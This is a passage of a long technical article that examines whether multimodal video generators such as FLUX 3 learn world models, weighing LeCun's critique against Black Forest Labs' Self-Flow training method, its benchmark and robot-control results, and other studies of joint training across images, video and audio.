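Part of LeCun's case now looks weaker. The lecture illustrated the failure of pixel prediction with blurry results from 2016, and in the interview LeCun said that producing a probability distribution over all possible frames was intractable. Flow models avoid the blur by taking many small steps, and they can generate a plausible video without computing the probability of every alternative. FLUX 3 generates 20 seconds of sharp footage this way. The objection about wasted effort is harder to answer. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and FLUX 3's training footage is more than a thousand times as long.

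It is also unclear how much physics a model must learn to generate good video. Black Forest Labs writes that a model that generates realistic video "has no choice but to learn contact, motion, weight, cause and effect". But training measures the error in the model's predicted velocity, averaged over all the tokens, rather than physical errors as such, and a ball that bounces too high may affect only a few tokens. A network can also do well by learning that things that look like bowling balls stay down and things that look like beach balls bounce. This works without learning anything about weight, but it fails for a beach ball painted to look like a bowling ball.

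### The company's concession

Black Forest Labs accepts part of LeCun's argument. In the companion post, the company distinguishes the quality of what a model has learned about the world from the quality of the features that hold it. A model could generate excellent video while the relevant facts were so tangled in its features that a robot controller could not use them. The company concedes that generative models tend to have this problem more than models trained specifically to produce good features, and that this puts "a ceiling on their usefulness". Chefer and colleagues likewise write that flow models "do not learn strong representations on their own".

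This matters for the five-step argument because it means that a model can generate good video without learning useful features. The company's remedy is Self-Flow, which also trains the network to predict, from a noisier version of the input, the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from a cleaner version. JEPA also predicts features, so Black Forest Labs has in effect added the kind of task LeCun favours to a type of generator he tells researchers to abandon. Chefer and colleagues hope that this will lead to world models with the realism of visual generators and the abstraction that planning needs.

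Self-Flow, however, predicts features that noise has hidden within the same clip, while LeCun wants a model to predict how those features will change after an action.

### Different things called a world model

Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Huh and colleagues use the term for knowledge of the probabilities of the events behind our observations. Black Forest Labs uses it for whatever allows FLUX 3 to simulate how scenes look, move and sound, and treats generation quality as a direct sign of how good the world model is. World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has a more spatial idea. Its goal, quoted in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, is to build models that can "perceive, generate, reason, and interact with the 3D world".

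Under LeCun's definition, the narrowest, a world model predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action. Brown University's report on the lecture (2026) quotes him as specifying an action "that you imagine taking". *From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority CNIL, similarly associates LeCun with models that represent both the real world and its possible future states.

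A video model can learn what usually accompanies an action and still be wrong about what the action would cause. Suppose that people in the training videos usually lift the plastic ball with one hand and the steel ball with two, so that 90 per cent of one-handed lifts involve the plastic ball. Given the start of a one-handed lift, the model should show the ball rising easily, and it will be right nine times out of ten. If a robot uses the same model to predict what would happen if it lifted an untouched ball with one hand, the ball will again look light 90 per cent of the time. But choosing to use one hand does not change the ball, so the chance that it is light is still 50 per cent.

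FLUX 3 falls somewhere between these senses. It predicts how a scene will develop, and the robot controller FLUX-mimic derives movements from the features behind such predictions. LeCun's lecture distinguishes systems that go straight from a situation to an action from systems that predict the consequences of several actions to find a good one. FLUX-mimic predicts a future, but Black Forest Labs' July posts do not describe it comparing the results of alternative actions. By LeCun's definition, good video and even successful robot control would not be enough to make FLUX 3 a world model.

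### Predictions that evidence can test

If the modalities help one another, a network trained on images, video and sound together should generate better video than an identical network trained on the same videos alone, and the advantage should shrink as the amount of video grows. Only a controlled experiment can show this, because FLUX 3 differs from its rivals in size, data and other ways. The claim about sound needs a stricter comparison, in which researchers remove only the audio from the training data. The model's videos of collisions should then look worse, even when judged without sound, while its videos of drifting clouds should hardly change.

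If FLUX 3's features describe the world, they should be useful for tasks it was not trained on. The clearest test is to freeze the backbone and train a small action decoder on top. That decoder should need fewer demonstrations than one built on a model trained only on images and text. Success would be weaker evidence if the whole backbone had to be retrained, because the missing knowledge could have come from the robot data.

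If predicting video teaches physics, the model should also get unusual cases right, such as the painted beach ball, where relying on association leads to the wrong prediction. Tests of physical realism can include such cases, but to support the claim in LeCun's sense, they would also have to vary the action within the same scene and check whether the predicted outcome changes as it should.

Human preference ratings of clips are the least direct test of the argument. A better model of the world should raise these ratings, but so should better lighting, sharper text or more carefully chosen training footage.

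## Self-Flow: the training method and its controlled experiments

Chefer and colleagues published Self-Flow in March 2026, four months before FLUX 3 launched. Their paper contains most of the controlled experiments behind the company's approach. They trained small networks with the same design and data, changing only the training method.

### Why denoising leaves features weak

In plain flow matching, every token in a training image gets the same amount of noise, and a network can often remove it using only the neighbouring tokens. In a picture of a church, for example, the network can restore a noisy patch of brick wall from the brick colour and mortar spacing in the patches around it, without any feature that represents the church. Chefer and colleagues write in the lay summary of their International Conference on Machine Learning paper that local tasks like this give a model "little incentive"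 to develop a global understanding of structure.

The usual remedy was external alignment, in which a flow model learns to match the features of a separate encoder whose features are already good. The best-known method is REPA, which Sihyun Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024. REPA normally uses DINOv2, an image encoder with 86 million parameters that Meta trained to group similar images rather than generate them. DINOv2 receives the clean image, while the flow model receives a noisy version. A small translation network converts the features from one of the flow model's layers, and an extra loss trains the model to bring the result closer to DINOv2's features. The flow model needs the encoder only during training.

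REPA speeds up training and improves the images, but a stronger encoder doesn't necessarily help more. When Chefer and colleagues replaced the usual DINOv2-B with larger and newer DINO models, the images got worse as the encoder got better. The smallest and weakest encoder gave the best score, and the most capable, DINOv3-H+, gave the worst. They attribute this to the flow model becoming tied to fixed features that suit some other goal. The experiment shows the pattern more clearly than the cause, but it does show that developers can't rely on better encoders to improve a generator.

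They also question how far earlier REPA results carry over to other data. Most of those results came from ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million labelled photographs. DINOv2's training data included ImageNet, plus 142 million web images its developers chose for their similarity to ImageNet. A company that wants one network for pictures, video and sound would also need a suitable encoder for each.

### The algorithm

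Self-Flow takes its target features from the flow model itself. It keeps two copies of the network. The student is the copy that training adjusts directly. The teacher is a slow average of past students, and after each training step its weights move a ten-thousandth of the way towards the student's:

teacher = 0.9999 × old teacher + 0.0001 × student

Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw two noise levels, t and s, independently of each other.
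2. Pick a random subset of the tokens, called the mask. Tokens in the mask get level s and all others get level t.
3. Give the student this mixed input, along with the noise level of each token. The student estimates a velocity for every token, as in plain flow matching.
4. Give the teacher the same image with the same noise, but with every token at the lower of the two levels.
5. Adjust the student to reduce both its velocity error and the mismatch between its features and the teacher's.

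The mask covers about a quarter of the tokens for images, half for audio and a tenth for video, where neighbouring frames repeat much of the same content. Since s can be higher or lower than t, the masked tokens can be noisier or cleaner than the rest.

Write τ for the list of noise levels, one per token, and low for the smaller of t and s. The two losses are

L_gen = average of ‖v(x_τ, τ) - (x_1 - x_0)‖²

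L_rep = -average of cos(h(x_τ, τ), f(x_low, low))

and the total is L = L_gen + γ L_rep, with γ set to 0.8. L_gen is the familiar flow loss, in which v is the student's velocity estimate. In L_rep, h stands for the student's features after a small translation network and f for the teacher's. The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It has a minus sign because training makes the loss as small as possible.

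Suppose an image has four tokens, each a single number. The two levels are 0.3 and 0.8, and the mask contains only the third token, which gets 0.8.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 2 | 1 | -1 | 2 |
| Noise | -1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Student's noise level | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Student's input | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Teacher's input, at 0.3 throughout | 1.1 | 0.7 | -0.4 | 1.7 |
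| True velocity | -3 | -1 | 2 | -1 |

The two inputs differ only in the third token. The student's version is mostly noise and has the wrong sign, so the other three tokens are the best guide to the teacher's features there. If the student estimates velocities of -2, -1, 0 and -2, its squared errors average 1.5. If its features match the teacher's with cosines of 0.95, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, the average cosine is 0.9 and the total loss is 1.5 - 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78. Raising the third cosine to 0.9 would lower the loss to 0.76.

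The student's features come from a layer about 30 per cent of the way through the network and the teacher's from about 70 per cent. Features that reflect the content of a picture tend to emerge deep in a flow model, so the student has to learn to compute them in an earlier layer. In Chefer and colleagues' tests, moving the student's layer between the fourth and the twelfth made little difference. Shallow teacher layers provided poor targets, and matching at a deep student layer interfered with generation.

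A network trained to match its own features could in principle collapse, as JEPA networks can, and produce features that carry no information about the image. The flow loss probably prevents this, since the student cannot estimate velocities from such features.

### Why only two noise levels

Chefer and colleagues also tried more obvious ways to make a network rely on context. One was to turn some tokens into pure noise and have the network reconstruct them from the rest. The other, diffusion forcing, gives every token its own noise level. Both produced considerably worse images than plain flow matching.

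The Self-Flow paper attributes the problem to a mismatch between training and generation. During generation, all tokens have the same noise level at each step, as it falls from pure noise to none, so the network needs to train on inputs like that. In these experiments, an image of 256 by 256 pixels had 256 tokens. If each token's noise level were drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of all of them exceeding 0.9, where generation starts, would be 0.1 to the power of 256, which is effectively zero. If the tokens share just two randomly drawn levels, the chance that both exceed 0.9 is 1 in 100. The two levels also fall within 0.1 of each other in 19 per cent of cases, which makes the input almost uniform. Full masking causes a similar mismatch because it repeatedly places pure noise beside much cleaner tokens, a combination that does not occur during generation.

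With two noise levels, the noise on any single token also has exactly the same distribution as in plain flow matching. Using two levels without the feature loss improved the images slightly.

### Results for one modality at a time

The researchers scored their models by Fréchet distance, a measure of how far generated samples differ as a group from real ones. A separate network turns both groups into features, and the measure compares the averages and the spread. For a single feature it is

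distance = (m_1 - m_2)² + (s_1 - s_2)²

where m_1 and s_1 are the average and standard deviation for the generated samples, and m_2 and s_2 are those for the real ones. Lower is better. The versions for images, video and audio go by the names FID, FVD and FAD. Each uses different features, so a FID of 4 and an FVD of 50 have nothing to do with each other.

All the networks in the table below use the FLUX.2 design, with 21 layers and about 625 million parameters. The image models trained for a million steps, the video models for 600,000 and the audio models for 350,000. Like Self-Flow, SRA (self-representation alignment), a 2025 method, matches a network's early features to a teacher copy's later ones, but it applies a single noise level to the student's whole input.

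| Training method | Images (FID) | Video (FVD) | Audio (FAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow matching | 4.08 | 50.95 | 148.9 |
| SRA | 3.70 | 49.75 | 147.2 |
| REPA with DINOv2 | 3.92 | 49.59 | not tested |
| REPA with another encoder | 3.97 (SigLIP 2) | 51.52 (Depth Anything 3), 53.55 (V-JEPA 2) | 148.9 (MERT) |
| Self-Flow | 3.61 | 47.81 | 145.6 |

Self-Flow had the best results for all three modalities. Compared with plain flow matching, it reduced the distance by 11.5 per cent for images, 6 per cent for video and 2 per cent for audio. The audio gain was larger, up to 5.5 per cent, with two other sets of audio features.

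The encoders that seemed best suited to video harmed video generation the most. V-JEPA 2 comes from the line of research that Yann LeCun recommends in place of video generation, and a generator trained to match its features made worse video than one trained without alignment. Chefer and colleagues suspect that relations over time are harder to learn than relations in space, which would make any conflict between generating video and matching an encoder's features harder to overcome. For audio, aligning with the music encoder MERT barely changed the main score and slightly improved the other two. These results are more consistent with the paper's statement that MERT brings no real benefit than with its later remark that REPA degrades audio.

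SRA achieves about four fifths of Self-Flow's improvement over plain flow matching for images, about half for audio, and under two fifths for video. So training a model to learn from a copy of itself accounts for most of the gain in images, and the mixed noise levels matter most for video. The paper gives one score per method, which makes it hard to know whether a gap as small as 3.70 versus 3.61 would appear again in a second training run.

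The researchers also tuned the two methods unequally for audio. They chose the best of six settings for plain flow matching but tried 24 for Self-Flow, because they also varied the size of its mask. The extra settings gave Self-Flow more chances to do well by luck, though the researchers show it ahead across most of that range. For video, they chose the distribution of noise levels by testing plain flow matching, which if anything favoured the baseline.

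Self-Flow scored better than REPA even when the researchers computed the image score with DINOv2's features, which REPA trains a model to match. Self-Flow scored 168.0 and REPA scored 173.4, where lower is better.

### ImageNet and the effect of guidance

The results were closer on ImageNet, the dataset on which REPA was developed. With a different network of about 675 million parameters, Chefer and colleagues report a FID of 5.70 for Self-Flow after 4 million steps, against 5.89 for REPA and 7.27 for SRA. Self-Flow took about 3 million steps to overtake REPA. REPA kept a small lead on Inception Score, an older measure of how recognisable and varied the pictures are.

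These scores were measured without guidance, which most image products use. With guidance, the network estimates the velocity both with and without the prompt at each step, and the generator exaggerates the difference so that the result fits the prompt better. *From SRA to Self-Flow* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on ImageNet with guidance. REPA scored slightly better (1.42) than Self-Flow (1.47) and SRA (1.58), and the order was the same at the higher resolution of 512 by 512 pixels. Self-Flow therefore roughly equals external alignment on photographs like those DINOv2 learned from. Its advantage is clearer on other data and on video, where a suitable encoder is hard to find.

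### Which part of Self-Flow does the work

Chefer and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time and retrained on ImageNet. FID worsened by more than 4 points without the feature loss, and by more than 1 point with the feature loss but only one noise level. Keeping the second noise level within 0.2 of the first was almost as bad as having no second level, so the two groups of tokens need substantially different noise levels. Replacing the cosine with a plain difference between features made training unstable, because the features kept growing.

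Linear probes support the claim that the features themselves improve. In a linear probe, researchers freeze a network and train a single linear layer on its features to identify what an image shows. One linear layer can do little by itself, so the probe succeeds only if the features already separate categories such as churches and barns. After 2 million training steps, Self-Flow's early and middle layers did much better on this test than those of plain flow matching.

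Researchers disagree about why the second noise level helps. Chefer and colleagues think that the network learns to infer noisy tokens from cleaner ones. Jiang and colleagues, several of whom had developed SRA, tested this by keeping both noise levels but blocking attention between the cleaner and noisier tokens, so that no information could pass from one group to the other. If the original explanation were right, the images should have got worse. Instead, on a smaller ImageNet model after 800,000 steps, FID fell from 25.19 to 25.06 (lower is better) and Inception Score rose from 66.8 to 72.9. Jiang and colleagues conclude that two noise levels work as data augmentation, because the network trains on more varied noisy versions of each image, much as if it had more images.

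Changing from one noise level to two improved FID from 26.34 to 25.19 in Black Forest Labs' own training runs. According to VentureBeat, the code the company released with the paper only generates ImageNet images, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the training.

The challenge is strong but has limits. When the mask covered half the tokens, blocking attention raised FID from 24.39 to 38.19. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the network never training on whole images, and mixing in some ordinary examples did lower the score to 24.15. Their equations always give the masked tokens the higher noise level. If their code does the same, masking a quarter of the tokens lowers the average noise from 0.5 to about 0.42, so their setup differs slightly from Self-Flow's. They also tested only still images, where the second noise level matters least.

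The argument about world models depends more on the explanation for Self-Flow's scores than on the scores themselves. A network that infers hidden parts of a scene from visible ones learns something about how scenes fit together, whereas one that benefits from augmentation may just be using its data more efficiently. The linear probes cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because they compare Self-Flow with plain flow matching and not with SRA.

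### Scale and cost

To test how Self-Flow scales, Chefer and colleagues trained text-to-image models with 290 million, 420 million, 625 million and 1 billion parameters. Self-Flow's lead over REPA grew with model size, and its 625-million-parameter model beat REPA's 1-billion-parameter model. This suggests that Self-Flow does not run into the limit they see in external alignment. However, the test covered only images, and its largest model was much smaller than commercial ones. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several modalities. In the sample images they show, it rendered text much better than plain flow matching did, but they report no scores for it.

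Self-Flow uses more compute per training step because the teacher also has to process the input. Chefer and colleagues don't report how much more, but a rule of thumb gives an estimate. Computing the adjustments to a network takes about twice as much compute as running it once, so an ordinary step is equivalent to about three runs. A full teacher pass adds a fourth, which raises the compute per step by about a third, or by about a quarter if the teacher stops at the layer whose features it supplies. Generation takes no extra compute because it uses only one copy of the network.

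The paper reports that Self-Flow learned about 2.8 times as fast as REPA on text-to-image. If that figure counts training steps, Self-Flow was still more than twice as fast after allowing for the teacher's extra computation. VentureBeat reported a saving of nearly 50 times over standard training, but it calculated this by multiplying the 2.8 by REPA's speed-up on ImageNet, where Self-Flow trailed REPA for most of the run.

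Self-Flow uses more compute per step than plain flow matching, so it had more compute in the video and audio comparisons, where both trained for the same number of steps. Extra compute can't explain its lead on ImageNet, where plain flow matching scored 8.3 after 7 million steps, worse than Self-Flow's 5.70 after 4 million.

### One network for images, video and audio

The mixed experiments bring the method closer to FLUX 3. Images, video and music each had their own input and output layers but shared all other weights. Every training batch contained only one modality, with images in 57 per cent of batches, video in 30 per cent and music in the rest. Chefer and colleagues trained ten networks, one with plain flow matching and one with Self-Flow for each of five sets of loss weights. Each cell of the table lists the score for plain flow matching first.

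| Loss weights for images, video, audio | Images (FID) | Video (FVD) | Audio (FAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.067, 0.319, 0.614 | 4.04 → 3.69 | 72.9 → 66.3 | 153.0 → 149.8 |
| 0.105, 0.506, 0.389 | 3.51 → 3.25 | 64.8 → 61.0 | 155.4 → 154.2 |
| 0.131, 0.628, 0.241 | 3.35 → 3.19 | 62.7 → 58.0 | 160.1 → 157.4 |
| 0.196, 0.079, 0.725 | 3.07 → 2.99 | 116 → 112 | 153.9 → 149.1 |
| 0.308, 0.123, 0.569 | 2.83 → 2.74 | 101 → 96.7 | 156.4 → 152.6 |

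Self-Flow improved every score under every set of weights, by 3 to 9 per cent for images, 4 to 9 per cent for video and 1 to 3 per cent for audio. These fifteen improvements came from separately trained pairs of networks, so they are much stronger evidence than a single improvement, which could be due to chance.

But both networks in each pair trained on all three modalities. They differ only in training method, so the table shows that Self-Flow beats plain flow matching in a shared network. The mixed experiments include no separately trained networks, so they can't show whether a shared network beats separate ones.

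### What the appendices say about joint against separate training

The paper's single-modality experiments include separately trained networks of the same size as the shared ones. For video and audio, the separate networks used the same data and autoencoders as the shared networks and scored better. With Self-Flow, the best FVD (lower is better) for a shared network was 58.0, against 47.81 for the video-only network. With plain flow matching, the figures were 62.7 and 50.95. The best shared audio score, where lower is also better, was 149.1, against 145.6 for the audio-only network. The image results can't be compared this way because the shared networks used a different image autoencoder and ten times as many images.

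This comparison was uncontrolled and unfair to the shared networks. Only 30 per cent of their batches were video, so a shared network would need 2 million steps to process as many video batches as the separate video network did in 600,000. Three separate networks also have three times as many parameters in total, and Chefer and colleagues write that the modalities have to split a shared network's capacity. Still, the scores give no evidence that training on images and music improved the video. If there was a benefit at this size, the disadvantages of sharing outweighed it.

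The experiment in Appendix F comes closer to a proper test. It compares a mixed start with a video-only start for generating video and sound together. With equal numbers of video training samples, the mixed start gave better video under both training methods.

That is evidence for joint training, but there are other possible causes besides the extra images. The mixed networks also had more training overall, and they already had working audio layers, which the video-only networks had to learn from scratch. The score measures only the pictures, not whether a mixed start improved the sound or its timing. The video-only network trained with Self-Flow beat the mixed network trained with plain flow matching, so the training method mattered more than the choice of modalities in this experiment.

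### Video with robot actions

The last experiment tested whether better features help with robot control. Chefer and colleagues took the two mixed networks with the highest weight on video, one for each training method, and gave them new input and output layers for robot movements. They then fine-tuned both for 100,000 steps on RT-1, a collection of 73,500 recorded episodes of a robot arm following instructions.

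The test took place in SIMPLER, a simulator for this kind of task. The network takes an instruction and a picture of the current scene, and generates 49 frames of video together with six actions. Each action is seven numbers, six for moving the arm and one for the gripper. The simulated robot carries out all six actions, SIMPLER produces a picture of the result, and the network repeats the process from that picture.

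The tasks fell into four groups: picking up a Coke can, opening or closing a drawer, moving one object near another, and opening a drawer to put something inside. After 30,000 training steps, the Self-Flow network was ahead in every group, and the plain network had never managed to put an object in the drawer. By 100,000 steps, the two networks did about equally well at picking up the can and at opening or closing the drawer, which each involve a single object, but Self-Flow kept a clear lead on the two harder groups.

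The pattern makes sense if Self-Flow's features represent relations between objects better, but it rests on few attempts. Each pass through the test had 15 attempts with the can, 18 with the drawer, 10 at moving objects together and 7 at the drawer-and-object task. The researchers ran two passes, so the complete failure on the drawer-and-object task at 30,000 steps means 0 out of 14. A network that succeeded 19 per cent of the time would fail all 14 attempts about once in 20 tests. The researchers report the spread between the two passes, not between repeated fine-tuning runs, which could vary more.

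The result shows that a better training method for generation can also improve robot control. But this experiment can't show that images or audio helped the robot either, because both networks were trained on the same mixture of modalities. The researchers also didn't freeze the network, as the stricter test would require.

### The chart that Black Forest Labs reprinted

Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 announcement and the companion post on mimic robotics both include a chart of these results. The left half compares generation errors, with plain flow matching set to 100 for each modality. The right half shows robot success during fine-tuning, averaged over the four groups. All the numbers come from the small research models, not FLUX 3.

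The caption does not specify which generation experiment the left half uses. On the main measures, Self-Flow would be at about 88 for images, 94 for video and 98 for audio if it uses the single-modality results, and at about 95, 93 and 98 if it uses the mixed networks with the highest video weight. Either way, the typical improvement is a few per cent.

The improvement on the right looks much larger. According to the community post on Hugging Face, success rose from 42 to 71 per cent. The paper's text describes which network did better but does not confirm these figures, since the success rates appear only in charts. The post's figures may be readings from the chart, so they are approximate at best. The overall average also gives each group equal weight, however few attempts it had. One more success in the 14 attempts at the drawer-and-object task would raise it by 1.8 points, while one more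 in the 36 drawer attempts would raise it by only 0.7.

In the companion post, Black Forest Labs says that Self-Flow reached a given success rate in half the training steps, and concludes that a robot needs less data to learn a task. The experiment supports the claim about steps but did not test the claim about data, because both networks were fine-tuned on the same 73,500 episodes. To find out whether Self-Flow requires fewer demonstrations, which are the expensive part of teaching a robot, researchers would have to repeat the fine-tuning with, say, half the episodes and compare the networks' success rates.

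## Experiments by other groups on training with several modalities at once

Chefer and colleagues compared training methods, so their experiments can't show what each modality adds to the others. Several other groups have tested this more directly by training similar networks with and without a given modality.

Even in a careful test, researchers must choose what to hold equal when they compare a mixed network with one trained only on video. They can keep the amount of video fixed and add text, which means the mixed network uses more compute, or keep the total amount of data fixed and replace some of the video with text, which means it gets less video. A mixed network may do better than the video-only network in the first comparison and worse in the second. The choice hardly matters for sound recorded with a video, because the soundtrack adds few tokens.

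### Adding sound to a video model

*Does Hearing Help Seeing?*, by Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025) at Peking University and Alibaba, is the closest test of the claim about sound. They continued training one copy of a 5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's video generator Wan2.2 on silent clips. They joined another copy to TangoFlux, a pretrained audio generator, and trained the combined model on the same clips with their sound. Both used flow matching and the same training settings. In the joint model's later layers, video and audio tokens attend to one another, but each modality keeps its own weights, so the design is closer to Ovi than to a fully shared network.

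The researchers ran the comparison on two collections, one of 2,954 two-second clips and one of 106,717 five-second clips from VGGSound, a dataset of YouTube videos. They judged only the pictures, using one automatic scorer for physical plausibility and another for frame quality. Higher scores are better, and each cell lists the video-only model first.

| Test clips | Physical plausibility | Frame quality |
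|---|---|---|
| A stick hitting various surfaces | 3.82 → 3.94 | 60.39 → 60.78 |
| Actions with closely matched sounds | 4.25 → 4.36 | 61.10 → 62.85 |
| Landscapes | 4.85 → 4.90 | 54.29 → 54.26 |
| VGGSound, sound tightly linked to the action | 3.99 → 4.09 | 60.18 → 60.93 |
| VGGSound, sound loosely linked | 4.43 → 4.44 | 59.68 → 58.45 |

Sound helped most where objects touch. Plausibility rose by about 3 per cent for the stick and by 2.5 per cent for tightly linked clips such as wood chopping, but by only 0.2 per cent for loosely linked ones such as rain or a passing aeroplane. The argument about the thud predicts this pattern. When prompted for someone sharpening a knife, the video-only model showed the blade gliding above the stone, while the joint model showed it touching the stone. The sorting was rough, though, since bouncing basketballs and bowling impacts ended up in the loosely linked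 group.

Wu and colleagues also showed ten people 50 pairs of clips, without sound and without saying which model had made each clip. The joint model matched or beat the other model on all four questions, with a clear lead in overall preference and physical plausibility.

There are two reasons to doubt that the joint model had learned more physics. First, it received a second prompt at generation time that described the sound. The captions for the stick videos often came from a model that could not hear the impact, and they described a stick waving in the air. The second prompt mentioned snapping sounds, so the joint model had better instructions. Giving both prompts to the video-only model would have removed this advantage. Second, the plausibility score did not fall (4.37 against 4.36) when the researchers cut the weight on audio errors to a tenth. It probably would have fallen if predicting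 the sound had taught the network about contact.

The gain also depended on the units used for tokens' positions in time, which differed between the two original models. When the researchers left the units unchanged, the joint model did worse than the video-only one on plausibility (4.22 against 4.27) and frame quality (57.76 against 59.04). It did better only after they rescaled the audio positions to match the video.

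Finally, the joint model was slightly worse at the training task itself. Its error on held-out video was less than 0.01 higher on both collections, even though it presumably had the noisy soundtrack as extra information. Any benefit was therefore in how the generated clips looked rather than in more accurate prediction of real ones.

### Weak links and null results

Training on paired clips does not guarantee that sound will shape the picture. *Beyond Co-Generation* (2026) measured how often one modality followed the other in JavisDiT++, a model for video with sound. The sound followed the picture 70 per cent of the time, but the picture followed the sound only 26 per cent of the time. Further training with flow matching alone helped marginally. Adding a loss that used features from a separate audio encoder raised the second figure to 47 per cent. These results fit Black Forest Labs' description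 of audio as the easy modality.

That model's developers had already found it difficult to move from separate to joint generation. In *JavisDiT++* (2026), training on 330,000 medium-quality clips gave better results than training on 120,000 good ones or 720,000 poor ones. Joint training seems to need data that is varied as well as clean.

*ViSSFlow* (2025) reports a null result for a model that adds both sound effects and speech to silent video. After the same number of passes through the data, the jointly trained network performed identically to networks trained on only one of the two tasks. Neither task helped the other, but developers still have a good enough reason to combine them, because one network can replace two without losing quality.

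*SyncVP* (2025) found that training on two modalities together from the start generally worked less well than training on each separately first. Its model predicts colour video and depth, the distance from the camera to each point. When trained on both from scratch, the model had an FVD of 158.53 on street scenes (lower is better). Training a separate network for each modality and then combining them reduced this to 84. Training from scratch did better on one measure of similarity to the real frames, but the two-stage method did better on most measures.

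*UnityVideo* (2025), however, reports that adding either depth or optical flow, a map of how each point moves between frames, improved video on every measure, and that adding both improved it further. Developers usually compute depth and flow maps from the video itself, without a second sensor. Maps made this way add no new observations, but they make motion and layout explicit, so the network has less to work out for itself.

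### Images as extra training for video

The case for combining images and video is older and stronger. In *Video Diffusion Models*, Ho, Salimans and colleagues (2022) trained models with zero, four or eight still frames added to each video clip. Adding more stills gave better samples. The stills came from the same collection of videos, so they introduced no new subject matter. Ho and colleagues attributed the gain to less noisy training, because each weight update drew on more varied examples.

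A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a clip has 16 frames, and the errors on any two frames have a correlation of 0.9 because the frames look so alike. The average error over the clip then has 91 per cent of the variance of the error on a single frame. Adding eight more frames from the same clip reduces this only to 90 per cent, while adding eight unrelated stills instead reduces it to 42 per cent.

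*A Survey* (2025), a review of work on consistency in video generation, explains that developers now usually add photographs from other sources to their video training data because good video is scarce, unlike good photographs. *Goku* (2025) compares two copies of an 8-billion-parameter image model that were trained on video for equal numbers of steps, one with images mixed in and one without. The copy trained without images tended to produce poor frames, but the evidence is sample pictures rather than scores. Both copies could already generate good images before the video training, so the added images may have done more to prevent forgetting than to teach anything new.

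*LayerFlow* (2025) also found that training on images made its videos more consistent and more attractive. But its model generates foreground and background as separate layers, and the image data supplied the clean examples of separated layers that it needed.

*Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) trained detectors of AI-made media and found that a small mixture of images and video beat larger collections of either one, so the gain did not come from having more examples. But the researchers tested the detectors on both images and video, which favours a detector trained on both. The result is also weak evidence about generation, since a detector can succeed by recognising the flaws that a generator leaves behind.

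### When competition turns into benefit

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) made the first broad attempt to predict whether modalities help or harm one another. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, they ran more than 250 experiments on models with up to 30 billion parameters. The seven kinds of data included text, speech, images, computer code and molecules. The models predicted one token at a time, as language models do.

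They began with a standard scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's error from its size and its data. For a single modality it is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large both become, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many runs. For a network that trains on two modalities in equal amounts, Aghajanyan and colleagues took the average of the two separate errors and added an interaction:

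L(both) = average of L(1) and L(2) - C + A' / N^a + B' / (D_1 + D_2)^b

C is the most the two modalities can gain from each other. The last two terms measure how much they compete for limited network capacity and limited training, and both terms shrink with scale. The modalities compete until the sum of these terms falls below C, after which they help each other.

Take invented constants: C = 0.12, A' = 20, B' = 30, and both exponents 0.25.

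| Parameters | Total tokens | Cost of competition | Change in error after subtracting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 billion | 0.200 + 0.095 = 0.295 | +0.175 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.112 + 0.053 = 0.166 | +0.046 |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.063 + 0.030 = 0.093 | -0.027 |

The two smaller networks also benefited from training on several modalities, but the drawbacks outweighed the benefit. A researcher who tested only those networks would conclude that the modalities harm each other.

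For speech and text, the fitted law predicted a crossing point at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter network on slightly more data, and it beat separate networks of the same size. However, they tested only one pair at that scale, and none of their pairs included video. The formula also averages the two errors, so one modality could improve while the other got worse.

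### What only matched examples can teach

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, criticise this and later laws for counting how much of each modality a network receives but not how many examples are paired across modalities. They held the amounts fixed and varied only how many examples were paired. In their clearest experiment, a network of 476,000 parameters had to name four digits from pictures and recordings. The picture alone gave the first digit, the recording alone gave the second, and either gave the third. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of a pictured and a spoken number, so a pictured 7 and a spoken 5 gave 2.

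Unmatched pictures and recordings helped with the first three answers but never with the fourth, the sum. Matched pairs helped with the sum only once the network had about 2,900 different pairs and had trained on pairs about 40,000 times in total. Mixing pairs in throughout training worked best. When the pairs came first, the network learned the sum and then forgot it.

The steel and plastic balls pose the same kind of problem, so the unmatched music in Chefer and colleagues' mixed networks could not have helped with it. Ma and Narayanan also found no evidence that hearing improves seeing. Once they corrected for whether the network had both inputs at test time, more matching made no difference to the answer that depended on the picture alone. But these networks were trained with the correct answer to each example, so they needed sound as a hint less than a video generator would.

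### Native multimodal pretraining

Most recent work trains one network on text and images, and sometimes audio or video, from the first step. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports 268 training runs with text, images and audio, including runs on each alone. The networks had between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters and used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights.

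They expressed help and harm as a change in how much the data was worth:

effective data = actual data × exp(v × other modality's share of the tokens)

The value v is positive when one modality helps another and negative when it harms it. The effect of images on audio had a v of -0.795, so in an even mixture of the two, each audio token was worth exp(-0.795 × 0.5), or about 67 per cent, of what it would be worth alone. The effect of audio on images had a v of 0.130, which would make image tokens worth 7 per cent more, but the estimate varied so much between model sizes that Khandelwal and colleagues treat it as zero. For image generation alone, v was 0.052. Text and images harmed each other, with v near -0.57 in both directions.

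The modalities also competed for the network's parameters. The researchers estimated that when audio made up a tenth of the training tokens, only about 19 per cent of the parameters were available to it, compared with 47 per cent for images and 66 per cent for text at the same share of tokens.

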